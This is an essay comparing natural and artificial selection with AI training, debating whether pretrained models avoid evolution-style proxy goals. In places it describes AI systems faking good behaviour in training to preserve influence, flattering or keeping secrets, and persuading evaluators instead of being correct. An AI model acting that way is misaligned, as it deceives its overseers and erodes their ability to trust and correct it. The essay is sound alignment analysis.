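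The wing experiment also shows how the replicator equation's rule that a frequency of zero stays at zero can mislead when applied to behaviour. Wing-spreading had a frequency of zero in *D. melanogaster*, yet switching on a few existing cells produced it. The experiment is evidence only about this movement, and nothing in it suggests that the females wanted to accept a male.

### Changes that go beyond reweighting

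Some differences between species involve more than changes in the strength of existing circuits. Male *D. melanogaster* vibrate their wings to produce two types of song, and *D. yakuba* males have lost one, the sine song. Brand and Coleman report that the neurons that start the singing are much the same in both species. But the TN1A neurons needed for sine song are missing or much rarer in *D. yakuba*, largely because they die during development. A change in strength alone could bring back a quiet circuit but not one whose cells are gone, though one could describe this loss too as turning a disposition down to zero.

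Evolution may also duplicate circuits. The copy can take on a new job while the original continues with the old one, as happens with duplicated genes. Farnworth and Montgomery think this probably contributed to the circuits for birdsong, and they cite fly pheromone circuits as another case. Brand and Coleman are more cautious and treat duplication in mating circuits as a hypothesis that still needs testing. If the hypothesis is right, some courtship circuits contain parts that their ancestors lacked, though those parts began as copies.

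Patterns of connection change too. O'Connell and Hofmann note that when mammals originated, the balance of inputs to the striatum shifted considerably towards those from the region that includes the cortex. Connections can also differ within a species. Masoumparast and colleagues describe a group of preoptic neurons in rodents that reaches the ventral tegmental area only in males, because hormones from the testes shape its development.

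On this evidence, the first premise of the pessimists' argument, that selection worked on inherited neural machinery, is about as secure as anything in the biology. The second, that selection mostly adjusted this machinery, is plausible if adjustment includes relinking, but the voles and *D. yakuba* show that it would be wrong if adjustment meant only reweighting in the strict sense. Nobody has counted the changes across all mating circuits, so "mostly" is a judgement. The available studies may also be biased towards finding adjustment, because researchers can most easily compare circuits that they can match between species, and could miss parts with no counterpart.

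The two premises don't show that the human sex drive became a proxy through adjustment. Animals were mating long before any of them could have had a concept of descendants, so our ancestors probably already had a drive to mate for its own sake. Selection may have changed whom humans desire, and when, while keeping the proxy. The vole's pair bond is better evidence that adjustment can give an old reward a new object, but that older drive, too, was already aimed at something more immediate than reproduction.

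### Sex without conception

The human sex drive is nevertheless the best example of decoupling, because it clearly passes the informed-agent test. People who use contraception know that sex can lead to pregnancy, and they try to prevent it while continuing to have sex. They are therefore neither making the beetle's mistake nor pursuing sex only as a step towards having children.

Having sex while trying to avoid conception is common. The United Nations estimated that in 2021, 874 million of the world's approximately 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 used a modern method of contraception. Another 164 million wanted to avoid or delay pregnancy but used no method. Some people use contraceptives for other reasons, such as painful periods or protection from infection, so the total isn't an exact count of people who want sex without conception, but even a much smaller number would show that the behaviour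 is common.

People can use contraception without having fewer descendants, though. A couple who have sex once a week for thirty years do so more than 1,500 times. They may use contraception nearly every time and still raise three children, each conceived when they chose. Contraception has separated their desire for sex from conception, but it may not have reduced their reproductive success.

Sexual desire, romantic attachment and parental care usually all contributed to reproduction in our ancestors, but each can occur without the others. Portillo and Paredes cite research finding that about 1% of people have no interest in sexual activity, although they may still want romantic relationships. Adoptive parents care for children who they know aren't genetically theirs.

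### Family size and reproductive success

Judging whether reproduction itself has declined requires data on births and survival. In its 2024 estimates, the United Nations put world fertility at about 2.2 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in the 1960s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself when few children die. National figures ranged from about 6 in Chad and Somalia to about 0.7 in South Korea.

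These figures overstate the fall in reproductive success, because far more children now survive. For most of human history the population grew very slowly, so the average woman can't have left many more than two children who grew up to have children. Women had more births than they do today, but many of their children died. About 96% of children now reach five, so 2.2 births produce about 2.1 survivors. The average woman today may therefore leave nearly as many surviving children as her distant ancestors did. Humans are still succeeding by Cannell's species-level measure, and the UN expects the population to grow from about 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

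South Korea, by contrast, has 0.7 births per woman, which makes each generation about a third the size of the one before. If that continued without immigration, there would be about one grandchild for every nine grandparents. South Koreans are wealthy and healthy by historical standards and could feed much larger families, so this is a large shortfall on any reasonable measure of biological success.

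Contraception can't fully explain low fertility. Fertility in France and several other European countries fell a long way in the nineteenth century, before the pill existed. Contraception makes it easier to have fewer children, but people also need reasons to want fewer, such as long education, women's opportunities for paid work, expensive housing and the expectation that their children will survive. The same sex drive is compatible with six children per woman in Chad and fewer than one in South Korea, so the difference must come mostly from people's circumstances.

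Many people also want more children than they have. A 2025 survey for the UN Population Fund covered more than 14,000 people in 14 countries. Nearly a fifth of adults of reproductive age didn't expect to have the number of children they wanted, and 39% of respondents cited financial limits. This supports Sotala's point that selection favoured wanting children as well as sex. Pessimists who cite only contraception leave out the drives that still lead people to have children on purpose.

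But wanting children isn't the same as wanting as many descendants as possible, and most parents who can afford a fifth child don't have one. Wanting two healthy, well-educated children is still much closer to that goal than wanting sex is.

Evidence from Sweden counts against an optimist's possible reply that small families maximise fitness in the long run. On that view, parents who invest more in each child end up with more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. In that population, having few children predicted that descendants would be better off socially and economically for several generations, but not that there would be more of them.

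### Selection since contraception

Effective contraception is very recent in evolutionary terms. The United States approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, little more than two generations ago. Suppose that 1% of people then had a fully heritable disposition that gave them 20% more children than everyone else. They would now make up about 1.5% of the population, by the earlier arithmetic for a steady advantage, and would need about 25 generations, or roughly 700 years, to reach half. Real differences in family size are only partly heritable, and customs change much faster, so a real disposition would probably spread more slowly and less steadily.

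Selection hasn't stopped, however. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that gene variants associated with more schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with more of these variants tended to have fewer children and have them later. The change shows that genetic differences still affect how many children people have, even in a rich country with easy access to contraception.

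If low fertility lasts for many generations, selection will probably favour traits that lead people to have larger families, perhaps a stronger desire for babies, a preference for starting early or a dislike of contraception. Only a dislike of contraception would restore the link between sex and conception. The other two would raise fertility by strengthening drives people already have, leaving sexual desire as separate from reproduction as it is now.

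## Why selection on inherited parts produced proxies

The taste for sugar and the sex drive belong to animals that inherited brains and appetites, but the inheritance may not be what made these drives proxies. At least five features of natural selection could have contributed:

1. Linking a new signal to an existing reward system takes fewer genetic changes than building a concept of nutrition or fitness.
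2. Ancestral brains had no concept of fitness for a drive to attach to.
3. Offspring arrive late and rarely, whereas food and sex give quick feedback.
4. Selection acts only on what animals do in the environments where they live.
5. Existing machinery limits which changes mutation can reach.

A pretrained start could protect an AI from some of these causes but not others. To tell whether a cause comes from inheritance itself, we can ask whether it would still operate in a lineage that had inherited nothing, and whether a richer inheritance would remove it.

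### Cheap links and missing concepts

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we like sweetness because a link between a taste and pleasure was much easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition. They add in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such a concept would have been useless without further genes for knowing how healthy foods look and taste.

A drive that needs several genetic changes can take far longer to arise than one that needs a single change. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of arising in any birth, and a population has a million births per generation. A drive that needs one change will arise about once a generation. If a drive needs two changes and neither is useful alone, both will appear together in a newborn about once in a million generations. With three changes, the wait is about a trillion generations. Real populations do better, because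 a partial change may be useful on its own or spread by luck. But it is still very hard for selection to produce a drive when none of the steps toward it are useful.

An inherited reward system made it easy to evolve a desire for sugar, so inheritance partly explains why animals ended up with a proxy. But an animal without a reward system would not have ended up wanting nutrition instead. Bacteria have no brain, yet they swim towards sugars, and even towards some similar molecules that they can't use as food. Whatever the starting point, a response to a simple signal is easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition. Inheritance mainly affected which proxy appeared, by supplying the pleasure that sugar came to trigger.

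The lack of a concept of fitness is a different kind of cause, because it was a gap in what our ancestors inherited, and a richer inheritance could have filled it. Of the five causes, this one gives optimists the most hope, since a language model may already represent what its developers want.

### An ancestor who understood fitness

If a population of hunter-gatherers a hundred thousand years ago had all grown up knowing exactly what inclusive fitness is, would selection have made their descendants want it?

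Knowing about fitness doesn't by itself produce children. Selection could strengthen a desire for descendants only if some people wanted them enough to plan for them, and if their plans worked better than following hunger, lust and affection. The strength of the desire would also have to vary with people's genes.

Suppose all of this holds, and people with the wish leave 1% more surviving children than people without it. If they start as 1% of the population, they will make up half of it after about 460 generations, or roughly 11,500 years. So selection could have produced the wish, given enough time.

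But even a 1% advantage may be too high an estimate. Where sweetness indicates ripe fruit and sex often leads to babies, the old drives already lead to many of the same choices as a wish for descendants. The wish would help only when it led to different choices, and people who planned badly would lose some of that benefit. If the gains and losses cancelled out, the wish would stay about as rare as it began.

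A wish to reproduce would be most useful where the old drives fail to produce offspring, as they can in a population with contraception. So selection for that wish may be strongest only after the drives have stopped being good proxies for reproduction, which is too late to prevent the mismatch. Even then, the wish would probably be added to hunger and lust without replacing them.

A real case resembles this experiment. Our ancestors presumably understood what grandchildren were long before anyone defined fitness, and wanting as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have been a much better guide to fitness than a sweet tooth. In an online debate, one participant reported that picturing a couple of grandchildren felt nicer than picturing none, but picturing a hundred felt worse. A desire to read books shaped this person's days far more than a desire for grandchildren did. One person's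 introspection is weak evidence, but few people seem to organise their lives around having as many grandchildren as they can.

The participant concluded that having a concept isn't enough for selection to turn it into a motive. Planning takes time and intelligence, and genes affect adult thoughts only through a long chain of development. The other side replied that evolution did give people some desire for grandchildren, and that genes may have had no convenient way to strengthen it.

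Selection could plausibly shape tastes in food more easily than a desire for grandchildren. The nerves from the tongue follow much the same route in everyone, so a mutation in a taste receptor has a predictable effect. But each person has to learn what a grandchild is, and probably no gene marks the neurons that come to represent the idea. This obstacle exists because genes shape adult minds only indirectly, so selection would have faced it even if our ancestors had fully understood fitness.

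### Slow feedback and easily learned values

Someone who finds a good patch of berries gets a reward within minutes. Any effect on their number of grandchildren won't be clear for decades, and nobody could trace it to the berries even then. An animal that learned only from its number of descendants would learn almost nothing before it died.

AI researcher Nora Belrose, by contrast, thinks evolution suggests that alignment should be easy. She argues that it is very hard to get any agent to pursue fitness reliably, because feedback on it is sparse and much of it comes after the agent's death. Food, sex, love and revenge give repeated feedback within a lifetime, and people pursue them fairly reliably. In her view, we should expect evolution to have produced values that are easy to learn.

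Yudkowsky and Soares also think evolution produced what was easy to produce. They judge the result a poor match for reproductive success, while Belrose judges it a good match for the things that helped our ancestors reproduce, such as cooperation, sex and a fear of death.

A critic of Belrose's argument replied that evolution had, in effect, moved to easier targets until it reached one that was easy enough, and that the resulting drives worked well enough until people invented contraception and processed food. Evolution also had an immense number of attempts, and any one failure was unlikely to ruin everything. The critic added that some people care about remote outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, worries about how much value the universe could lose over astronomical timescales, and quick feedback doesn't obviously explain that. Belrose answered that such concerns came from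 thousands of years of cultural development, and that developers could teach them to an AI by training it to imitate the human thinking behind them.

A mind built from nothing would also struggle to learn from how many grandchildren it had, so inherited brains don't cause the problem of slow feedback. But Belrose's conclusion is reassuring only if what developers want is easy to learn. They can score a polite tone immediately, while advice meant to leave someone better off in ten years presents much the same problem that evolution faced, and it is tempting to score the person's approval today instead.

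### Past environments and limited reach

Selection can act only on what animals do in the environments where they live. This would also be true of a lineage that had inherited nothing, so inheritance isn't the cause of the proxies. A good inheritance could partly make up for this limit, though. When two dispositions do equally well, selection leaves the odds between them unchanged, so a lineage that already leaned towards the target would keep leaning that way.

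Limited reach, by contrast, results directly from inheritance. Selection can use only existing variation and what mutation can produce from it, and basic motives can be hard to shift. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that domestication typically changes how easily a behaviour starts but leaves the behaviour itself intact. Farm pigs are less active and vigilant than their wild counterparts, but they still have a strong urge to build nests. When researchers selected red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans, the birds became calmer and explored less but remained just as motivated to perch and bathe in dust.

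This conservatism makes unwanted inherited drives hard to remove, but it could also protect wanted ones.

### Belyaev's foxes

Artificial selection helps to separate these causes. Like natural selection, it starts with inherited drives, and the animals presumably have no concept of what the breeder wants. But breeders choose the selection criterion, can apply it without waiting to count descendants, and control much of the environment. If starting with inherited drives were enough to produce badly aimed ones, breeders should get them about as often as natural selection does.

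In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, for tameness. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) reports that he started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms. An experimenter put a hand into each fox's cage, and Belyaev bred from those that responded less fearfully. The programme later required active friendliness, such as whining and tail-wagging. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, only about 5% of males and 20% of females in each generation became parents. With equal numbers of each sex, that is 12.5% overall, close to the 10% given in *Human Social Evolution*.

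Most of the original foxes were fearful, aggressive or both, but a few were calmer and somewhat curious about the gloved hand. Behaviour changed quickly over the first ten generations. Belyaev wanted tame foxes, and the ones he bred seem to like people. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* describes them as eager for human contact and playful, much like puppies. *Being a Dog* adds that they have much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood than unselected foxes.

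Belyaev's foxes came from farmed stock, although popular accounts often say that he started with wild animals. Lord and colleagues trace them to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton established the first fox farm in 1887. In 1928 Leo Frank, a fur industry promoter, supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. Geneticists examined DNA inherited through the mother from 24 of the experiment's foxes, and all of it matched Canadian foxes. A later study, described by the Institute for Genomic Biology in Illinois, also found that the Novosibirsk foxes have the same origins as other farmed foxes.

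*Being a Dog* states that the Canadian fox population had already been through more than 50 generations of selection for docility. Lord and colleagues found no reports of deliberate selection for friendliness, although experts at the time linked docility to having more young. Farmers may have selected for docility without meaning to, because most foxes wouldn't breed in captivity.

Critics also question the side effects that made the experiment famous. Some of the tame foxes had floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, which Belyaev attributed to selection for tameness. Lord and colleagues point out that white patches and floppy ears had already appeared on the Canadian farms. White patches occurred in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, but chance can cause differences that large in small populations. Only 0.23% of the selected foxes and 0.17% of the unselected ones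 had ears that were slow to stand up. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* notes that such traits also appeared in foxes that the Russian researchers had bred for aggression. A published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that Lord and colleagues defined domestication traits too strictly.

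The criticism makes the experiment a more useful comparison with reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. The foxes show that selection can quickly amplify a friendliness that some founders already had, which is close to reweighting in the strict sense. They no longer show that it can quickly turn a wild animal into a friendly one. The founders mattered a great deal. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred, and the experiment ended.

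### Herding dogs

Shepherds needed more complicated behavior than friendliness, and they got it by altering the wolf's hunting sequence. *The Role of Olfaction in Dogs* describes how a wolf notices its prey, fixes its eyes on it, stalks, chases, bites, kills, tears the carcass apart and eats. Breeders strengthened some of these steps and weakened others. *Holding back the genes* explains that border collies stalk and chase livestock but hold back from the later steps, whereas guarding breeds such as the Maremma live among livestock without hunting them. Breeders exaggerated a different part of the hunt in pointers, whose frozen posture is a prolonged version of the pause before a pounce, according to *Homozygosity mapping and sequencing identify two genes that might contribute to pointing*.

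Much of the genetic variation behind these differences seems to be older than dogs. Emily Dutrow, Elaine Ostrander and colleagues identified ten major lineages using genomic data from more than 4,000 animals and behavioural surveys covering more than 46,000 dogs. NHGRI's *Canine brain wiring influenced by human-driven breeding practices* (2022) reports that many of the variants that define these lineages also occur in modern wolves. In sheepdogs, the distinctive variants involve how neurons form circuits early in development. Breeders may therefore have changed some of the wiring, as well as the strength of existing circuits, mostly by selecting from inherited variation.

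Other studies have looked for the genes involved. *Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding* suggests that changes in the regulation of nervous system development contribute to herding. *The Influence of Environmental and Genetic Factors and Training Background* (Pilarczyk, Pilarczyk and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that linked herding to 44 places in the genome across 130 breeds. It also discusses three genes associated with predation that may have helped breeders suppress the urge to kill. A separate comparison of 12 herding breeds with 91 others found signs of selection in hundreds of genes, including one involved in spatial memory. Its lead author, Hankyeol Jeong, called the evidence for selection "suggestive, not conclusive" in Cosmos' *That dog herds ducks, kids, just about anything*.

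Breed is still a poor guide to how any one dog will behave. *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes* surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs and found that breed explained only 9% of the differences in behaviour between individuals. It attributes the behaviours people associate with modern breeds to thousands of years of selection before those breeds existed. This is a reason to be cautious about what recent breeders achieved, but the example still holds because people used dogs for work long before kennel clubs existed.

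The altered hunt works well on farms. *Sequential Analysis of Livestock Herding Dog and Sheep Interactions* describes dogs moving sheep through yards, where single sheep tried to escape more than three times a minute. The dogs spent much of their time stalking, and the researchers recorded no bites. Training partly explains this, because even well-bred dogs need it to work safely.

In towns, dogs can direct the same drive at other targets. Oregon Humane Society's *Herding Breeds* warns that dogs without livestock may herd children, other pets, cars, bicycles "or anything that moves", and that they tend to nip. The American Kennel Club's *Why Does My Dog Herd My Kids* gives owners a similar warning. A collie that has lived with a child for years presumably doesn't mistake the child for a sheep, so its herding looks more like a proxy drive than the beetles' pursuit of beer bottles does. The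 dog seems to want to control moving things, and on a farm those were usually livestock.

Other dogs, like herding dogs, were bred for jobs that cause trouble in new surroundings. Pongrácz and Dobos (2026), in *Dog Breeds for the Future*, cite centuries of London records in which useful watchdogs gradually became nuisance barkers. They also note that many owners want a strongly attached dog but expect it not to mind when they leave for the day. Breeders can also choose a bad criterion. Some breeders of fashionable dogs keep using animals with chronic health problems, such as the breathing difficulties of short-faced breeds.

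Both the foxes and the collies came from selection on inherited dispositions, but the collies' drive misfires more obviously. The most likely reason is that many collies now live in very different conditions from those in which shepherds selected them, while the experimental foxes still live in much the same conditions. The foxes' tameness could also misfire in a new setting, since a tame fox released into the countryside might well walk up to a hunter.

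Inheritance explains why the collie's drive consists of stalking and chasing, but not why the dog chases bicycles in a suburb. A robot trained from scratch to keep moving animals together, and tested only on sheep farms, might chase them too. Inheritance did play a part, however, by limiting what shepherds could select for. Wolves presumably had no wish to help a farmer keep a flock together, so shepherds couldn't strengthen that wish and had to use parts of the hunt instead.

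### Breeding as a comparison for AI training

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that natural selection is a fairly weak analogy for training AI, mainly because developers can deliberately shape the training. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy. If people bred humans to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction), he expects they would quite likely have both traits across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, he thinks the breeding might not break down until far beyond current human abilities.

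In online discussion, Christiano has also argued that evolution did nothing to prevent its results from failing in new conditions, whereas developers can train an AI on cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behavior. A shepherd could do something similar by testing young dogs around children and bicycles and breeding only from those that ignored them. Christiano also thinks that breeding an animal for docility is much easier than breeding it to care about something precise and complicated, and that training an AI to accept correction is more like breeding for docility.

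The foxes are evidence for Christiano's view on docility, but they were a favourable case because a fox can't work out why someone is putting a hand in its cage. Christiano accepts that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any motives might behave well in training to preserve its influence. A person in his imagined breeding programme could also pretend to be friendly to have children. Breeders of foxes and dogs have never had to deal with such pretence, so their successes provide little evidence about it.

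A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, gave a different answer to the breeding argument. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection hid them from their prey but left them conspicuous to everyone else. On this view, developers will similarly get good behaviour on whatever they check, but an AI may become very strange in ways they don't check. Dog breeders wanted pugs and bulldogs without breathing problems and couldn't get them, even though they started with a familiar animal that varies in fairly predictable ways. AI systems are much less constrained.

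Zack M. Davis, who wrote *The Standard Analogy*, objected that this treats every AI that could pass the tests as a serious possibility. Neural networks favour simple patterns that fit their data, so some outcomes are much more likely than others. The MIRI staff member agreed that networks favour simple patterns but didn't think this tendency was strong enough to rely on. Davis agreed that developers may not know which training examples would produce the behaviour they want.

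The tiger and the collie in the suburb are good examples of how selection can miss what nobody checks. But the remark about familiar animals is a problem for the pessimists' larger argument. If breeders are safer because they start with a dog, then a well-understood set of inherited dispositions offers some protection, even though it doesn't rule out proxy drives. The disagreement is then partly about whether a pretrained model is more like a dog or an animal that nobody has bred before.

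## What a pretrained language model inherits that an ancestral brain did not

A breeder who starts with a dog knows roughly what earlier breeding has left in it. The pessimists' fifth premise is that reinforcement learning on a pretrained model is like natural selection in the relevant respects. Whether that holds depends partly on whether developers know their starting model as well as the breeder knows the dog. Writers also disagree about which part of AI development corresponds to evolution, and what the human sweet tooth implies for AI depends on which part it is.

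### What evolution corresponds to

The pessimists compare evolution to reinforcement learning, and the inherited brain to the pretrained model. In both cases, a process that favours certain results acts on something that already has dispositions. By this analogy, the AI counterpart of the hummingbird's taste for sugar would be a drive that reinforcement learning had attached to a new object.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, compares evolution to pretraining instead. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called pretraining "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built in most of that ability. Developers don't know how to rerun evolution, but they can train a model to imitate human documents, which gives reinforcement learning a workable starting point. Karpathy calls the resulting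 models ghosts rather than animals and is wary of drawing lessons about them from biology.

Patel objected that the genome is far too small to specify a brain's connections, so evolution must have supplied a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, less than a gigabyte of information, while a brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Karpathy largely agreed, but said that pretraining both fills the network with knowledge and builds general routines for solving problems. He would like to keep the routines and remove much of the knowledge, because he thinks models rely on it too heavily.

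If pretraining is the counterpart of evolution, reinforcement learning is more like an upbringing, and the counterpart of the sweet tooth is something the base model has before anyone rewards it. The human case would then be a warning about learning from text, but weak evidence about whether rewards add new drives. The target would also differ, because pretraining favours accurate prediction, which developers don't want an assistant to pursue for its own sake. They would lose nothing they wanted if the model didn't care about it.

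Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, argues that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, through the brain's reward circuits and learning rules, and that each person then formed values from experience. He thinks that once we know someone's reward circuits, way of learning and surroundings, we can learn nothing more about their values from their evolutionary history. On this view, evolution corresponds most closely to the developers' search for network designs, reward functions and training procedures, and a whole training run corresponds to one human life.

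In his later essay, Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the mix of genes. AI developers do nearly the reverse, using most of their computing power on one large training run and little on the search for better methods. Pope also sees ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs on different data, since people alive today grew up and learned among supermarkets. He therefore rejects the usual story that evolution trained humans in one environment and then released them into another.

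This fits some human values better than others. Pope's example of a love of dogs depends on a person's experience. But newborn babies already like sweet tastes, and hummingbirds judge a drink in about a quarter of a second with a receptor that selection altered. If Pope's mapping is right, the sweet tooth corresponds to a badly chosen reward function. It is then a useful warning about what developers choose to reward, since they can easily reward a model for pleasing people when they meant to reward it for helping them. It is not evidence that a model trained on good rewards will pursue something else.

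Pope doesn't claim that people end up wanting whatever rewarded them. He points out that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed someone they loved. He still finds the link between rewards and values reassuring, because someone who grew up loving dogs would be very unlikely to wipe them out after gaining great power. In an online discussion, a defender of the evolutionary comparison accepted Pope's analogy but drew a gloomier conclusion, that an AI's values would differ both from what scored well in training and from what its designers wanted.

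Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's claim that before human culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it. He replies that young animals learn by imitation, acquire microbes from their mothers, are affected by hormones and other conditions before birth, and inherit structures such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit thinks these neurons look like machinery for copying. He argues that if passing on learning was so valuable, and animals had the means, it would be strange for evolution to have left it almost unused until humans. He thinks culture may have started a second evolutionary process, and that nobody understands this history well enough to draw firm conclusions about AI from it. One reader objected that a dam isn't knowledge,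 and that imitation shows an animal how to do something but not why it works.

Kulveit was answering a claim about how suddenly AI abilities might grow, but his reply also matters for values. A child who picks up its parents' fears and manners hasn't developed them all from its own rewards. This makes the child somewhat like a language model, which is trained first to imitate people and then on scores for its outputs. The similarity weakens Pope's view that each brain starts over, but it doesn't make evolution any more like reinforcement learning.

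| Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of the sweet tooth | Where the danger would lie |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A drive that rewards add or redirect | Rewarding a pretrained model |
| Pretraining | A drive the base model already has | Learning from human text |
| Search for training methods | A reward function that pays for the wrong thing | The developers' choice of rewards |

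The fifth premise depends on evolution resembling reinforcement learning. The resemblance is close enough to show that a kind of failure is possible, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often it happens, because selection affects a brain only indirectly, through genes and development. In 2022, when predicting what AI systems will value, Pope put about 60% of the weight on human learning and about 4% on evolution. He later said he had moved a good deal of weight to results from machine learning, which seems like the right direction.

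### Two kinds of starting stock

Even if evolution is analogous to reinforcement learning, selection and training began with very different material. The ancestral brain was in one respect the better starting point, because most drives that had done badly in earlier environments had already disappeared. The hummingbird's appetite, for example, had been feeding its ancestors for millions of years before mutations linked it to sugar.

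An ancestral brain's drives had already helped animals survive and reproduce, but a base model's dispositions have no similar record of serving the developers' goal. Pretraining strengthened whatever helped predict text, whether the text was a swindler's emails or a nurse's notes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the concern that post-training builds an assistant out of fragments of many speakers, which may leave it with values nobody intended. It proposes adding a persona of the developers' choosing to the pretraining text, so that they select some of the dispositions that post-training starts from.

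A pretrained model also inherits a far wider range of dispositions than an ancestral brain did. An ancestral bird had one set of appetites, but a base model can write as a nurse or a swindler, and much of its training text comes from people who were trying to explain something or help someone. Developers can therefore look for a disposition they like before they start strengthening any, whereas natural selection depended on mutations to produce new ones.

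What the model inherits also seems to last. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. These directions form early in pretraining, and adding one from an early version of the network to the finished assistant's activity still changes how strongly the assistant shows the trait. The paper concludes that pretraining sets the persona and later training only changes how strongly it is expressed, which would be reweighting in the strict sense.

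That conclusion is probably too simple. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants absorb traits from human characters who resemble them. Many of these traits are odd habits that no coherent character from pretraining would explain, such as bringing up crows or bees in response to something unrelated. The model could already write about crows, and training connected that ability to a new trigger, so this is closer to relinking. A persona that mostly survives from pretraining can still pick up connections that nobody wrote into it.

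### Whether the target is already there

The optimists' best reason for rejecting the fifth premise is that the model's inheritance includes the target:

1. A pretrained model already represents what people want, including what it is to be helpful or honest.
2. Training can attach the model's behaviour to that representation.
3. So the developers' target is available to be strengthened, as fitness never was for natural selection.

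The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues against Yudkowsky and Soares on this point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. A language model has to learn what "honesty" means long before it reaches its final form, and he thinks this makes the concept more likely to structure the model's motives. Pope adds that no ancestral human valued fitness as such, so there was no variation in that trait for selection to act on.

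Alex Turner, an AI researcher whom Pope quotes, suggests how the attachment might happen. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, people who never think about fitness can't come to value fitness. By the same reasoning, when a model reaches a good answer by working out what would help the user, reward should strengthen that step.

It is hard to deny that models represent what people want in everyday cases, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept something close to this premise. The premise is less secure where people disagree. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied to Pope that many people want to do what is right, although even philosophers can't agree on what that is. A model might represent a dozen rival accounts of what is right, and Dai asked how anyone could make sure that it learned to value the correct one.

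The second premise requires a step from knowing about values to caring about them. A base model can write a convincing villain, which also takes a good grasp of honesty, so understanding honesty is not enough to make a model honest. There is some evidence that training on a bare description can affect what a model does. Marks and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although none of the training had demonstrated this. The experiment does not show whether the effect would last if a different behaviour scored better in training.

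The inference to the conclusion also has a gap, because reward can strengthen things other than the target. If a model reaches an answer by working out what will win the user's approval, reward strengthens that step instead, and in ordinary conversations this often leads to the same answer as pursuing the target. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a situation as ambiguous when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. It proves that training in such a situation may produce an agent that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal, though it doesn't establish how often this happens.

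*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that training updates can't distinguish what made a task learnable from what merely accompanied it in the data. Training can therefore strengthen either one. Sober's example of hearts that both pump and thump raised the same difficulty.

Human text contains many alternatives to helpfulness. Marks and colleagues describe features (patterns in a network's internal activity) that are strongly active when people in the pretraining text flatter someone or keep a secret. When researchers strengthened these features in an assistant, it also flattered or became secretive. Natural selection did not start from a comparable record of other people's vanity and deceit.

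Sometimes the rewards favour the wrong alternative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Even a perfect concept of correctness would not have helped much there, because the feedback rewarded persuasion.

Developers can influence what a model learns from its training examples. Marks and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. When the researchers reworded the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the models no longer showed this broader change. The code was much the same, but it no longer suggested a malicious author. Developers have an advantage here over fox breeders, who could not explain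 to a fox why a hand was coming into its cage.

### Which feature a trained model follows

Researchers can test whether models rely on the intended feature when another fits equally well. The best-known early case is a game-playing agent from a 2022 study by Langosco and colleagues. In training, a coin always sat at the end of the level, and the agent learned to get there. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end as before. But that agent had no pretraining on human text, so people who expect pretraining to protect against proxy goals can fairly set this case aside.

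In 2020, Alex Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned language models on sentences where a grammatical feature and a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contained the word "the", always pointed to the same label. They then tested the models on sentences where the two features pointed to different labels. Models learned to represent the grammatical features after fairly little pretraining, but needed far more before they relied on them over the superficial ones. A model pretrained on about 30 billion words did this fairly often, while those pretrained on a billion or fewer mostly didn't. The result gives some support to both sides, because representing a feature wasn't enough to make a model rely on it, but more pretraining did make models more likely to rely on the intended one.

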